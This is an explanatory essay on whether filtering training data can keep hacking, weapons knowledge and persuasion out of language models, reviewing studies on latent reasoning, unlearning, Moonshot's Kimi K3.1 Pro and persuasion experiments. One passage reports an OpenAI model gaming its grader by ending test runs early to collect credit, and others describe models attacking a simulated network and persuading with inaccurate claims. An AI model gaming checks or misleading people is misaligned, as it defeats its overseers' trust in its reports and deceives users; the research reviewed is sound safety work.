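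GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both, so the ability may grow with scale. Treutlein and colleagues still thought that the models of the time were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge this way, because it would take much more complex reasoning. They also fine-tuned only on hints, whereas a filtered pretraining corpus would scatter the hints among trillions of unrelated tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such dilution makes even openly stated facts harder to learn. The variety of pretraining text might make inference easier, however. Both GPT models are now several generations old, so their success rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

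### Combining facts without writing anything down

A model would usually need several facts to recover a missing procedure, so it matters whether it can combine facts it learned separately. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested this with invented people. Four models were taught that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models recalled each fact perfectly and usually answered the combined question correctly if they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though their training had included 450 worked examples about other couples.

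The order in which a model stores facts could explain some failures, but not all of them. A model's layers run one after another, so it has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the one that holds Hay's birthplace. If facts were stored at random, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should have been near 50 per cent. The models also failed when the researchers forced the right order by training the first kind of fact into early layers and the second into later ones.

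The models succeeded in other conditions. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language was Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language, because it had learned about Python in pretraining. Models also succeeded when both new facts appeared in the same document or prompt. The Python case is closer to that of a filtered model, which would be combining a few stray facts with many well-learned ones.

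Newer models do better. In January 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published results on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). Answering immediately, Anthropic's Opus 4 got 31 per cent of two-fact questions and 7 per cent of three-fact questions right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60 and 34 per cent. If every further fact lowered Gemini's success rate by the same proportion, its success rate on a chain of ten facts would be

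$$0.60 \times \left(\frac{0.34}{0.60}\right)^{8} \approx 0.6\%$$

This extrapolates a long way from two figures, and it applies only to immediate answers. Most current models write out their reasoning first, which let even Balesni and colleagues' models succeed. So the weakness offers little protection, though it gives developers who monitor the written reasoning a chance to notice what a model is working out.

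### Could a model start from first principles?

A clever enough system might not need hints at all. The best-known statement of this idea is *That Alien Message*, a 2008 story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. In the story, the average IQ is 140, and people receive a message in flickering stars at one bit per second. After a month and a half they have about 4.2 million bits, which encode a picture of another universe. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals. Physicists work out much of that universe's physics, and humanity outwits the aliens who sent the pictures. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently, and claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

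His argument rests on how much evidence can do in principle. On average, one bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. If a theory takes $K$ bits to write down, and a reasoner who favours simple theories gives it a prior probability of $2^{-K}$, the least data that could single it out is

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{2^{-K}} = K \text{ bits}$$

The equations of physics are short, and a single photograph contains millions of bits.

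Yudkowsky adds that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation. A reply by titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, turns on much the same point. Newton's theory says that all masses attract each other. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, should therefore pull on each other with a force of

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2} = \frac{6.67 \times 10^{-11} \times 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-12} \text{ newtons}$$

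In ten seconds, this attraction would move each apple about a nanometre. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of that, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder, and its direction isn't random enough for the effect to average out over many videos. Henry Cavendish needed a specially built balance, a 160-kilogram ball and a case that kept out draughts to measure such a force. The evidence for general relativity came from a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and from the sun's bending of starlight by an even smaller angle. Without these observations, a reasoner who favours simple theories has no reason to prefer Einstein's. titotal illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics whose code included neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity.

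Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be among the machine's hypotheses, and listing a theory is much easier than knowing it is true. titotal accepts that an AI with the same experimental results people had could work far faster than they did.

A filtered language model should therefore recover some kinds of knowledge more easily than others. It could calculate how much energy a reaction releases from values in standard tables, which no developer would want to remove. But biologists tested viral vectors to find out which ones carry genes into non-dividing cells, the subject of a WMDP question. Theory might suggest candidates without establishing which ones work. Laboratory procedures depend heavily on such measured details. A filter that removes a conclusion but leaves the measurements in the corpus protects much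 less than one that removes both.

### Tests of rediscovery

To test whether a model can rederive a historical discovery, researchers can leave it out of the training text. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) discusses a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a model whose knowledge stops in 1911, four years before Einstein completed general relativity. The developer would withhold only the theory and still supply the observations available before it.

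*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version of GPT-1900 trained in a similar way. The model is given evidence such as the photoelectric effect and has to explain why nineteenth-century physics can't account for it. The model scored 0.58 on its developer's physics test. This is weak evidence of rediscovery, because the developer used reinforcement learning to reward good explanations, and modern physics could have influenced the scoring. Stray modern text in the training corpus could also spoil such a test, and talkie's developers found some in theirs.

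Models can also pass a test by recognising the historical episode behind it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 20-billion-parameter model was shown pairs of rival explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the existing theory. Over 60 trials, it was right 87 per cent of the time with the original names and 48 per cent with the names disguised, where guessing would give 50. It still identified Einstein's relativity every time, because the algebra was recognisable. Invented physics avoids this problem. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) proposes giving models an unfamiliar framework and separately testing how they infer its laws, formulate them, make predictions and review the results.

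Whether language models can make original leaps is disputed. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) recounts Zahavy's argument that Newtonian physics faced no decisive crisis when Einstein began his work, so his key idea can't have come from compressing data. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) considers the matter open, because laboratories have confirmed some predictions of hypotheses proposed by an AI system called Co-Scientist. Someone who wants a model to rederive a known weapon also knows that a solution exists, an advantage Einstein lacked.

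A model that guesses at a missing step will get some guesses wrong. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) places discoveries on a small frontier of conjectures, with far more falsehoods beyond it, and argues that even this frontier doesn't fully separate discoveries from hallucinations. Someone would have to test the guesses, which takes equipment and skill. Automated laboratories, in which an AI system designs experiments and robots carry them out, may speed up the testing.

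### How a prompt restores removed knowledge

A user can spare the model most of this work by describing the missing idea. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, divide knowledge into axioms, or basic facts, and theorems that build on them. In their example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer who wants to forbid tigers can delete the definition of a tiger, but the model still needs "big" and "striped" to reason about zebras. A user can then supply the definition in one sentence. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the model without the forbidden knowledge, and $\hat{X}$ the forbidden questions, then

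$$\hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}) \approx M(\hat{X})$$

At best, a filter or unlearning method leaves a model as if it had never seen the forbidden text, and even such a model can recover what was left out. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to screen what users ask and what the model answers. They expect this screening to have limits too, since the same question can be harmless in one context and harmful in another.

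*UnUnlearning* reports no measurements, and its example suits its argument because every axiom that defines a tiger also applies to some permitted animal. If recognising a tiger also required a measurement that no permitted animal shared, a filter could remove that measurement without affecting what the model knows about zebras. A user could then put it in the prompt only if they already knew it. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could use biology abstracts in a prompt, but someone had to choose and supply the right ones.

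### Search tools and the dispute over filtering

A model with a search tool can look for the missing measurement itself. In early 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, gave this on X as one reason the company had decided filtering was not the right approach to chemical and biological weapons. He granted that real ignorance would protect against both jailbreaks and stolen weights. But removing only text directly about these weapons had made little difference to what the models could do, and broader filtering had given mixed results. He thought an effective filter would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the model became far less useful to scientists. He expected the problem to grow as models do their own research with tools instead of relying on what they learned in training. Anthropic had also tried filtering this kind of data, but Wei wrote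 that "it wasn't enough assurance against misuse". The company preferred classifiers it could update against new jailbreaks.

Wei gave no figures. His account sounds more pessimistic than the filtering study Anthropic had published in 2025, but the two are compatible because the drop in that study was small in absolute terms.

Kyle O'Brien, who led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, replied in a personal capacity. He asked how elaborate Anthropic's filter had been, whether the company had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, and whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. His own team had added general biology documents in this way, which prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. He stressed that open-weight models are a different case, because no company can screen their conversations. He wanted to study how filtering works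 in larger models, but a shortage of computing power had delayed the work.

Another participant in the discussion took Wei's argument further, saying that even with a perfect filter, a model could find the knowledge on the web and reason about it. The developer would then need to train the model not to do so or monitor its use, and if either worked, the filter would be unnecessary. This argument is convincing only if the training or monitoring works almost every time. With a less reliable monitor, a filter still helps, because the model has to search for each missing fact, and every search gives the monitor another chance to catch it.

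### What a model adds to a search

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues played down the risk from search tools, since a person could use them without the model. By autumn 2026, O'Brien (2026) had decided that this view was short-sighted and reflected the chatbots of the time. He writes that although he knows how to code, he still gets "tremendous uplift" from a fleet of Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock. Such agents can find information, read it and act on it. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens of search results.

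O'Brien now worries that his paper was too optimistic. He thinks filtering alone can't make open-weight models safe, because an attacker can fine-tune them or put the missing text in the prompt. A robust method would have to stop a model from learning the subject later or reasoning about it in context, and he believes this needs new science rather than more of the known techniques.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can instead keep the documents it left out of training in a separate database, which the model can search only for approved users. Ordinary software then controls access, so the company can withdraw someone's permission, record which documents the model retrieved, and update the collection without retraining the model. This would address one complaint from Anthropic, which has called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with a fixed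 set of capabilities.

But the database protects only documents that are hard to find elsewhere. Many biology papers are public, so the company would also have to restrict what the model can reach through web search. Approved users might also get less help than from a model trained on the subject's background. The company could add some of that background to the database, but the model would have to retrieve the right parts and work through them every time.

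## Can programming, or hacking alone, be kept out?

A laboratory measurement may appear in only a few papers, but millions of people write programs in public, explain them and ask for help when they fail. A developer who wants to limit what a model can do with computers could try to exclude all programming, or only offensive security, which is breaking into systems. The builders of C4 came close to excluding programming in 2019, for reasons unrelated to safety. Moonshot AI tried to exclude only offensive security in 2026.

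### The curly-bracket rule

Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google built C4 to train a language model called T5. They wanted ordinary prose, but some web pages contained code. They dropped every page with a "{" because many programming languages use curly brackets and English rarely does. They also deleted any line that mentioned JavaScript, because many pages carried a notice asking visitors to switch it on.

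The rule removes nearly every page that shows a program in C, Java or JavaScript, since those languages wrap blocks of code in curly brackets. Python marks blocks by indentation and needs the brackets only for a few purposes, so many short Python scripts pass, as do most database queries and simple commands. The rule also keeps writing about code that includes no sample, such as an explanation of how to sort a list or a forum thread about a crash. It removes some pages without code, including mathematics pages with formulas typed in LaTeX, which puts the parts of a fraction in curly brackets.

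The curly bracket disappeared almost completely. The developers of CodeT5, a later model for programming, found that T5's vocabulary had no curly brackets, so T5 replaced them with a marker for unknown symbols. But T5 could still learn to write code that didn't need them. In 2021, Torsten Scholak and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 on several thousand examples of English questions translated into SQL, a language for querying databases. It then wrote queries that returned the right answer to about three quarters of questions about databases it hadn't seen.

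Models can also pick up programming from pages that merely discuss it. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), Jacob Austin, Augustus Odena and colleagues at Google tested a 137-billion-parameter model whose developers had not deliberately included source-code files in its training text. The text included tutorials, question-and-answer sites and other pages that mixed code with prose, which made up less than 1 per cent of the tokens. Given a few examples in the prompt and 80 attempts at each problem, the model solved 59.6 per cent of a set of beginners' Python problems at least once. Many of the pages it learned from would also have failed the bracket rule.

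Training on general web text helped much less on a stricter test. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2021 that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, solved none of the HumanEval programming problems at the first attempt. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, solved 11.4 per cent after training on the Pile, about 8 per cent of which was code from GitHub. Excluding code files can therefore make a model a poor programmer, but further training may undo this. After the same fine-tuning, talkie, whose corpus predates digital computers, solved almost as many real programming problems as its web-trained counterpart.

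### What a model loses without code

A model trained without code might also reason less well about other things, since programs set out step-by-step reasoning unusually explicitly. Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere tested this in *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024) by pretraining models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters on different mixes of code and text. Compared with training on text alone, adding code raised scores by up to 8.2 per cent on reasoning in ordinary language and up to 4.2 per cent on world knowledge, and it raised programming scores twelvefold. The percentages are relative, so an 8.2 per cent gain would raise a score of 50 to about 54.

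Aryabumi and colleagues varied the share of code in the training corpus from none to all of it. Reasoning was best when code made up about a quarter of the corpus, and knowledge of the world was much worse once code had displaced most of the text.

In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024), Jackson Petty, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Tal Linzen tried to separate the benefit of adding code from the harm of removing text. In one set of runs, they kept the total amount of training data constant, so code replaced text. In another, they kept the amount of text constant and added code. Models trained with more code did better at mathematics and at tasks with a structured answer, such as translating a sentence into a logical formula, but could do worse on tasks that depend on grammar and word forms, and on questions about the real world.

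Some of the benefit of training on code seems to come from practice in keeping track of changes. Najoung Kim, Sebastian Schuster and Shubham Toshniwal (2024) asked models what was in each of several boxes after a series of moves. Models with extra training on code did better than the models they were built from, while extra training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit. Predicting what a program prints requires similar tracking, because its variables change as it runs.

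However, the benefit to reasoning may not require working code. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Abdul Waheed and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on altered versions of code and found that pseudocode and flowcharts could work as well as the original programs. If the same is true of pretraining, a developer could remove all working code and keep much of the benefit, but the model would still learn a good deal about programming from the pseudocode.

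The pretraining experiments used small models, and the gains in reasoning were modest. Excluding programming would be a much larger loss in practice, because models that act as agents do so mostly by writing programs and commands. They also commonly call tools in JSON, a format that encloses every request in curly brackets. Few developers would give this up to prevent hacking, so the narrower aim of excluding hacking alone matters more.

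### Moonshot's attempt to remove only hacking

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and released its weights in early November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas. As this training grew, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier's newsletter post *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding material.

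It then compared the released model with a version trained without these removals. Moonshot's own test, xdev-bench-hard, uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code the model chooses while the usual defences are on. The comparison version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0 per cent.

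The predecessor had scored only 33, according to Colville, in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, a newsletter by an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. So the removals prevented only about a sixth of the improvement:

$$\frac{90.5 - 81.0}{90.5 - 33} \approx 17\%$$

Allowing three attempts per task hides part of the removals' effect. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeds with probability $p$ on one attempt would solve $1-(1-p)^3$ of the tasks. The two scores would then correspond to success rates of about 54 and 42 per cent per attempt, and the predecessor's to about 13 per cent. By this measure, the removals prevented more than a quarter of the improvement over the predecessor.

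The next table compares these results with others that Moonshot published. All figures except those for K3 and the version without removals come from *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The first three tests measure exploitation, and Terminal-Bench measures general work by coding agents.

| Model | xdev-bench-hard | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
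|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33 | – | – | – |
| K3.1 Pro without removals | 90.5 | – | – | – |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0 | 74.7 | 20.7 | 65.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7 | – | – | 42.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1 | 54.4 | 15.0 | 41.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 83.0 | 30.4 | 57.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 91.0 | 34.5 | 66.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100 | 42.4 | 58.2 |

All five scores in the first column are multiples of 1/21, to within rounding, so the benchmark probably has 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it has 21, the version without removals solved 19 and the released model solved 17, so the measured effect of the removals is two tasks. If the two versions were equally good and differed on only two tasks, the version without removals would be the one that solved both a quarter of the time, by chance. The increase from the previous model's 7 tasks to the released model's 17 is much harder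 to explain by chance.

Other comparisons give some evidence that removing security material had a real effect. K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra by 7.5 points on Terminal-Bench but scored less than half as much on ExploitGym. DeepSeek's model was far behind K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench but ahead on exploitation, though by just one task if there are only 21. This is the pattern that removing security material should produce. But the same article shows K3.1 Pro scoring 38.1 to Astra's 68.1 on a test of scientific work in the terminal, and Moonshot hadn't tried to remove science, so models can have uneven strengths without any filtering.

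### What outsiders have been able to test

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested K3.1 Pro independently. Colville reports that the model got the highest score of any open-weight model on the company's cybersecurity tests and refused no questions on safety grounds. Such tests can measure how well the model hacks, but measuring the effect of the removals would also require the version Moonshot did not release.

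Government evaluators had tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on a simulated company network with no active defenders, in which an attack takes 32 steps. According to NIST, the US standards institute, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. This result is a baseline for measuring K3.1 Pro's progress, although the steps aren't equally difficult.

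The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes Moonshot's aim as not releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot never claimed to have made the model ignorant of hacking. By its standard, a model that solves four fifths of the tasks can count as a success as long as closed models do better. How far the model trails them depends on the test. Colville puts it 3 points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one important benchmark, while the table shows it 25 points below Astra on ExploitBench.

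The removals may also be easy to reverse. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the licence lets anyone fine-tune the model. Security researchers publish detailed accounts of the flaws they find, which could be used as training data. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes at full precision, far too much for a home computer, but an organised criminal group or a government could rent the hardware.

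### Why most of the ability remained

If the security material had been the only source of K3.1 Pro's ability, removing it should have lowered the model's score by far more than 10 points. The filter may have missed a lot. Maier points out that the announcement gives no information about the training data, so outsiders can't estimate the filter's recall. Alternatively, K3 may have already learned about security in pretraining. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* places the removals in mid-training and reinforcement learning, and a model built on K3 would inherit whatever K3 had learned from earlier web pages. In that case, Rathi and Radford's finding that late filtering is much less effective would apply here.

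But even a perfect filter would leave the skills that hacking shares with ordinary programming. Suppose a program reserves space for a 64-character customer name and never checks the name's length. A programmer investigating why it sometimes crashes and an attacker looking for a way in would both read the code, work out what a longer name would overwrite, and try one to confirm it. Using the crash to take control of the machine requires further knowledge, but much of that is about how processors and operating systems manage memory, which students learn from standard textbooks.

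Public code also includes a history of past flaws. When a project fixes a security hole, the change shows which lines were wrong, even if the accompanying note is only "check length". A filter that searches for hacking terms would miss that change. Removing every such fix would deprive the model of some of the best examples of how to write safe code. Defenders need those examples too, and Moonshot presents the model partly as a tool for finding and fixing flaws.

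A recent test shows that hacking can draw on many areas of computing. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a well-protected simulated network in every completed run. The UK's AI Security Institute gave them an objective but no plan for reaching it. They used knowledge of protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography, and when they were stuck they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built tools. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better start than intended. The test also does not establish that general knowledge is enough, because the models had presumably read about hacking too. But a developer who wanted to remove everything they drew on would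 have to remove much of computer science from the training corpus.

The GRAM experiments, which confined cybersecurity text to a removable module, don't settle the question either. They measured how well a model predicts such text, and a model could get worse at that and still be able to find a flaw in a program.

### Skills that no document teaches

Reinforcement learning adds a source of ability that no corpus filter touches. The model makes an attempt $y$ at a task, a program gives it a reward $R(y)$, and training adjusts the weights to increase the average reward:

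$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\right]$$

Apart from the reward, the expression inside the brackets is the same as in pretraining, which also raises the log-probability of a text, but here the model wrote the text itself. If the reward is 1 when a repaired program passes its tests and 0 otherwise, the model learns from its own successful repairs, including methods that nobody has written down. AlphaZero, a system from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human chess player in 2017 by playing against itself, without studying human games.

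Ordinary coding tasks can reward a model for acting like a hacker. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that was being trained to write programs that passed a set of tests. It found and exploited a flaw in the grading system that let it end the run before all the tests had been carried out and still receive credit.

More innocent tasks train some of the same methods. Moonshot's announcement describes K3.1 Pro working on a simulator of human walking. When adjusting the reward failed to improve the arm movements, the model tested how the simulator behaved, and according to Maier it found and corrected 36 errors in the calculations for the shoulder muscles. People also discover security flaws by testing a system for places where its behaviour departs from what its designers intended, so removing security exercises does not remove this kind of practice.

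Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. *Kimi K2* describes the field as moving toward models that "acquire new skills beyond their training distribution", but does not present this as a finding. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that, given very many attempts at each problem, models without reinforcement learning solved at least as many problems as models with it. The trained models mainly succeeded more often on the first attempt. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a small model for much longer and reported that it solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt.

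For a developer trying to prevent hacking, it matters less which side is right than how often the model succeeds before this training begins. Take some invented numbers. If a model solves a kind of task once in 20 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts will include at least one success 96 per cent of the time, so training has something to reinforce. If filtering lowers the rate to once in 1,000, that falls to

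$$1 - 0.999^{64} \approx 6\%$$

Learning would then start much more slowly, but over thousands of tasks the model would still have some successes to build on. A filter can stop this only by making success so rare that training almost never rewards it. That is plausible for a procedure that depends on several measurements the model can't guess. It is much less plausible for finding a bug, because a good programmer with no security training will occasionally find one by accident, and a computer can check immediately whether the attack worked.

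## Can persuasion and manipulation be kept out?

A computer can check whether an exploit worked, but only people's reactions show whether an argument persuaded them, and ordinary writing is full of such reactions. Advertisements and sermons are written to move people. Advice columns explain why a brother-in-law took offence and how to win him round, and arguments on web forums show which replies made someone back down. A developer who wanted a model that couldn't persuade would have to remove material found in most writing about people.

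Manipulation is a narrower category than persuasion but no easier to label. It usually means influencing people by misleading them or getting around their judgement, for instance with lies or false urgency. The notice "only two rooms left at this price" on a hotel website is manipulative if it is false, but a classifier can't distinguish it from a true notice using the page alone, because the wording is the same.

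### What a filter would have to cut from a novel

In Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* (1813), George Wickham deceives Elizabeth Bennet soon after they meet by telling her that Mr Darcy cheated him of a post in the church that Darcy's father had promised him. In fact, Wickham had given up the post in return for £3,000, and had later tried to elope with Darcy's fifteen-year-old sister for her fortune.

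Elizabeth believes Wickham partly because Darcy insulted her at a ball, which left her ready to think badly of Darcy. Wickham also lets her questions draw the story out, and he exposes Darcy while claiming that respect for Darcy's father prevents him from doing so.

A filter for deception would probably pass this conversation, because it reads like an honest man confiding in a friend. The truth comes out nineteen chapters later, in a letter from Darcy. Elizabeth then rethinks the conversation and realises that a stranger should never have told her such things, and that she believed them out of vanity. These later pages explain most clearly how the lie worked, and also teach readers to resist one like it. To remove the lesson, a filter would have to delete the insult, the lie, the letter and Elizabeth's reflections, which would leave little of the plot. The story also appears in school essays,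 reviews and summaries of the films.

Removing all books would be simpler but would make the model less capable. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the Pile, leaving out one kind of source at a time. Books made up only 7 per cent of the text, but leaving them out lowered question-answering scores by 2.7 per cent on average. Leaving out code, legal texts or academic papers did less harm, although each made up a larger part of the corpus.

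### What makes a model persuasive

The largest study of persuasion by language models suggests that much of their persuasiveness depends on ordinary facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, nine minutes long on average, in which the model tried to persuade them. The researchers compared the second ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and over a third of the effect remained a month later.

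Among models with the same post-training, each tenfold increase in pretraining computation raised persuasiveness by 1.8 points. But pretraining computation combines a model's size with the amount of text it trained on, and the researchers didn't vary what the text contained, so the trend can't show which documents the ability came from.

Post-training could matter as much as scale. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, which was probably the same size. The researchers also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. They had a chat model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9. By the trend for scale, a gain of 3 points would otherwise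 take about 44 times as much computation:

$$10^{3/1.83} \approx 44$$

This procedure left the small model's weights unchanged. It only selected the more persuasive replies from those the model could already write. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, however, had no significant effect on persuasion. If adding thousands of successful examples makes so little difference, removing some explicit examples from a corpus of trillions of tokens may also make little difference.

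The researchers also randomly assigned the models one of several persuasion strategies. An instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from psychology did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Tailoring the conversation to the participant added less than half a point.

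So a developer who removed every book on rhetoric, salesmanship and psychology would still leave the model with the most effective strategy for persuasion, which depends on facts about hospitals, taxes and immigration. The model needs those facts for many other purposes.

The more persuasive versions also tended to be less accurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62 per cent of its claims right, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a larger Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model can therefore mislead people by making more claims than it can get right, even if it has learned nothing about deception, so removing text about manipulation wouldn't prevent this.

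### Competing with champion debaters

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models with people who persuade for sport or for a living, using the same kind of before-and-after ratings on ten political issues. The table shows how far each group shifted opinions compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the models shifted them.

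| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
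| Elite debaters after coaching | 16 hours of paid research, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the issues themselves. For the coaching, they practised against the model that had beaten them and could look up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching raised their score by only a point, which could have been due to chance.

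The models' main advantage was speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all groups and models, this number closely predicted how persuasive a conversation was, and participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

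The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, though. Coaching raised the debaters' claims per conversation by 1.6, or 54 per cent, which implies a rise from about 3 to about 4.6. The slowed models made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but were no more persuasive.

The experiment suggests that filtering the training text could affect only part of the models' persuasiveness. At full speed, the models shifted opinions by nearly 14 points, but about 4 of those points depended on speed and length, which have nothing to do with the training text. The other 10 roughly match what a coached champion achieves at the same pace. That ability might come partly from text about persuasion, and partly from general knowledge and fluent writing, but the experiment can't separate these sources.

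In a further test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised 21.3 pence more per person than a neutral chat did. Canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for seven years raised 6.6 pence more. The model was more than three times as effective, but this ratio is rough because the true figure for the canvassers could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

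The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations and found that the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human effect was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable after four and a half months. Participants were paid to take part, and people who can ignore a chatbot may be harder to persuade.

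### What happens when developers filter out toxic text

Experiments with toxic language, such as insults and threats, give the best evidence on filtering out bad conduct. Longpre and colleagues scored the documents in C4 with Perspective API, a tool that estimates how likely a comment is to seem toxic. They removed documents that scored above various thresholds and trained a model on each version of the corpus.

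Heavier filtering made the models write less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. Removing the most toxic 39 per cent of documents also lowered scores on question answering by 2.7 per cent, perhaps partly because less text remained. Removing the least toxic 8 per cent raised those scores by 1.7 per cent and produced the models that were best at recognising toxicity.

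Filtering out text about manipulation could have a similar drawback. A model trained on little of this text might fail to detect that a user is manipulating it, or that a user is describing a partner who isolates her from her friends.

Training on clean text after pretraining doesn't solve the problem either. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports that this extra training made models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but they could still continue a prompt with toxic text. It suggests that models may never fully forget the toxic text they were trained on.

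If later training can't erase toxicity, it may be better to teach a model to recognise it clearly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using models of about 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on the same set of about 20 billion tokens from C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse, up to a quarter of the corpus. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a concept as it writes, and DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how toxic the models' writing was on a scale from 0 to 100.

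| Method of reducing toxicity | Without 4chan | With 10 per cent 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
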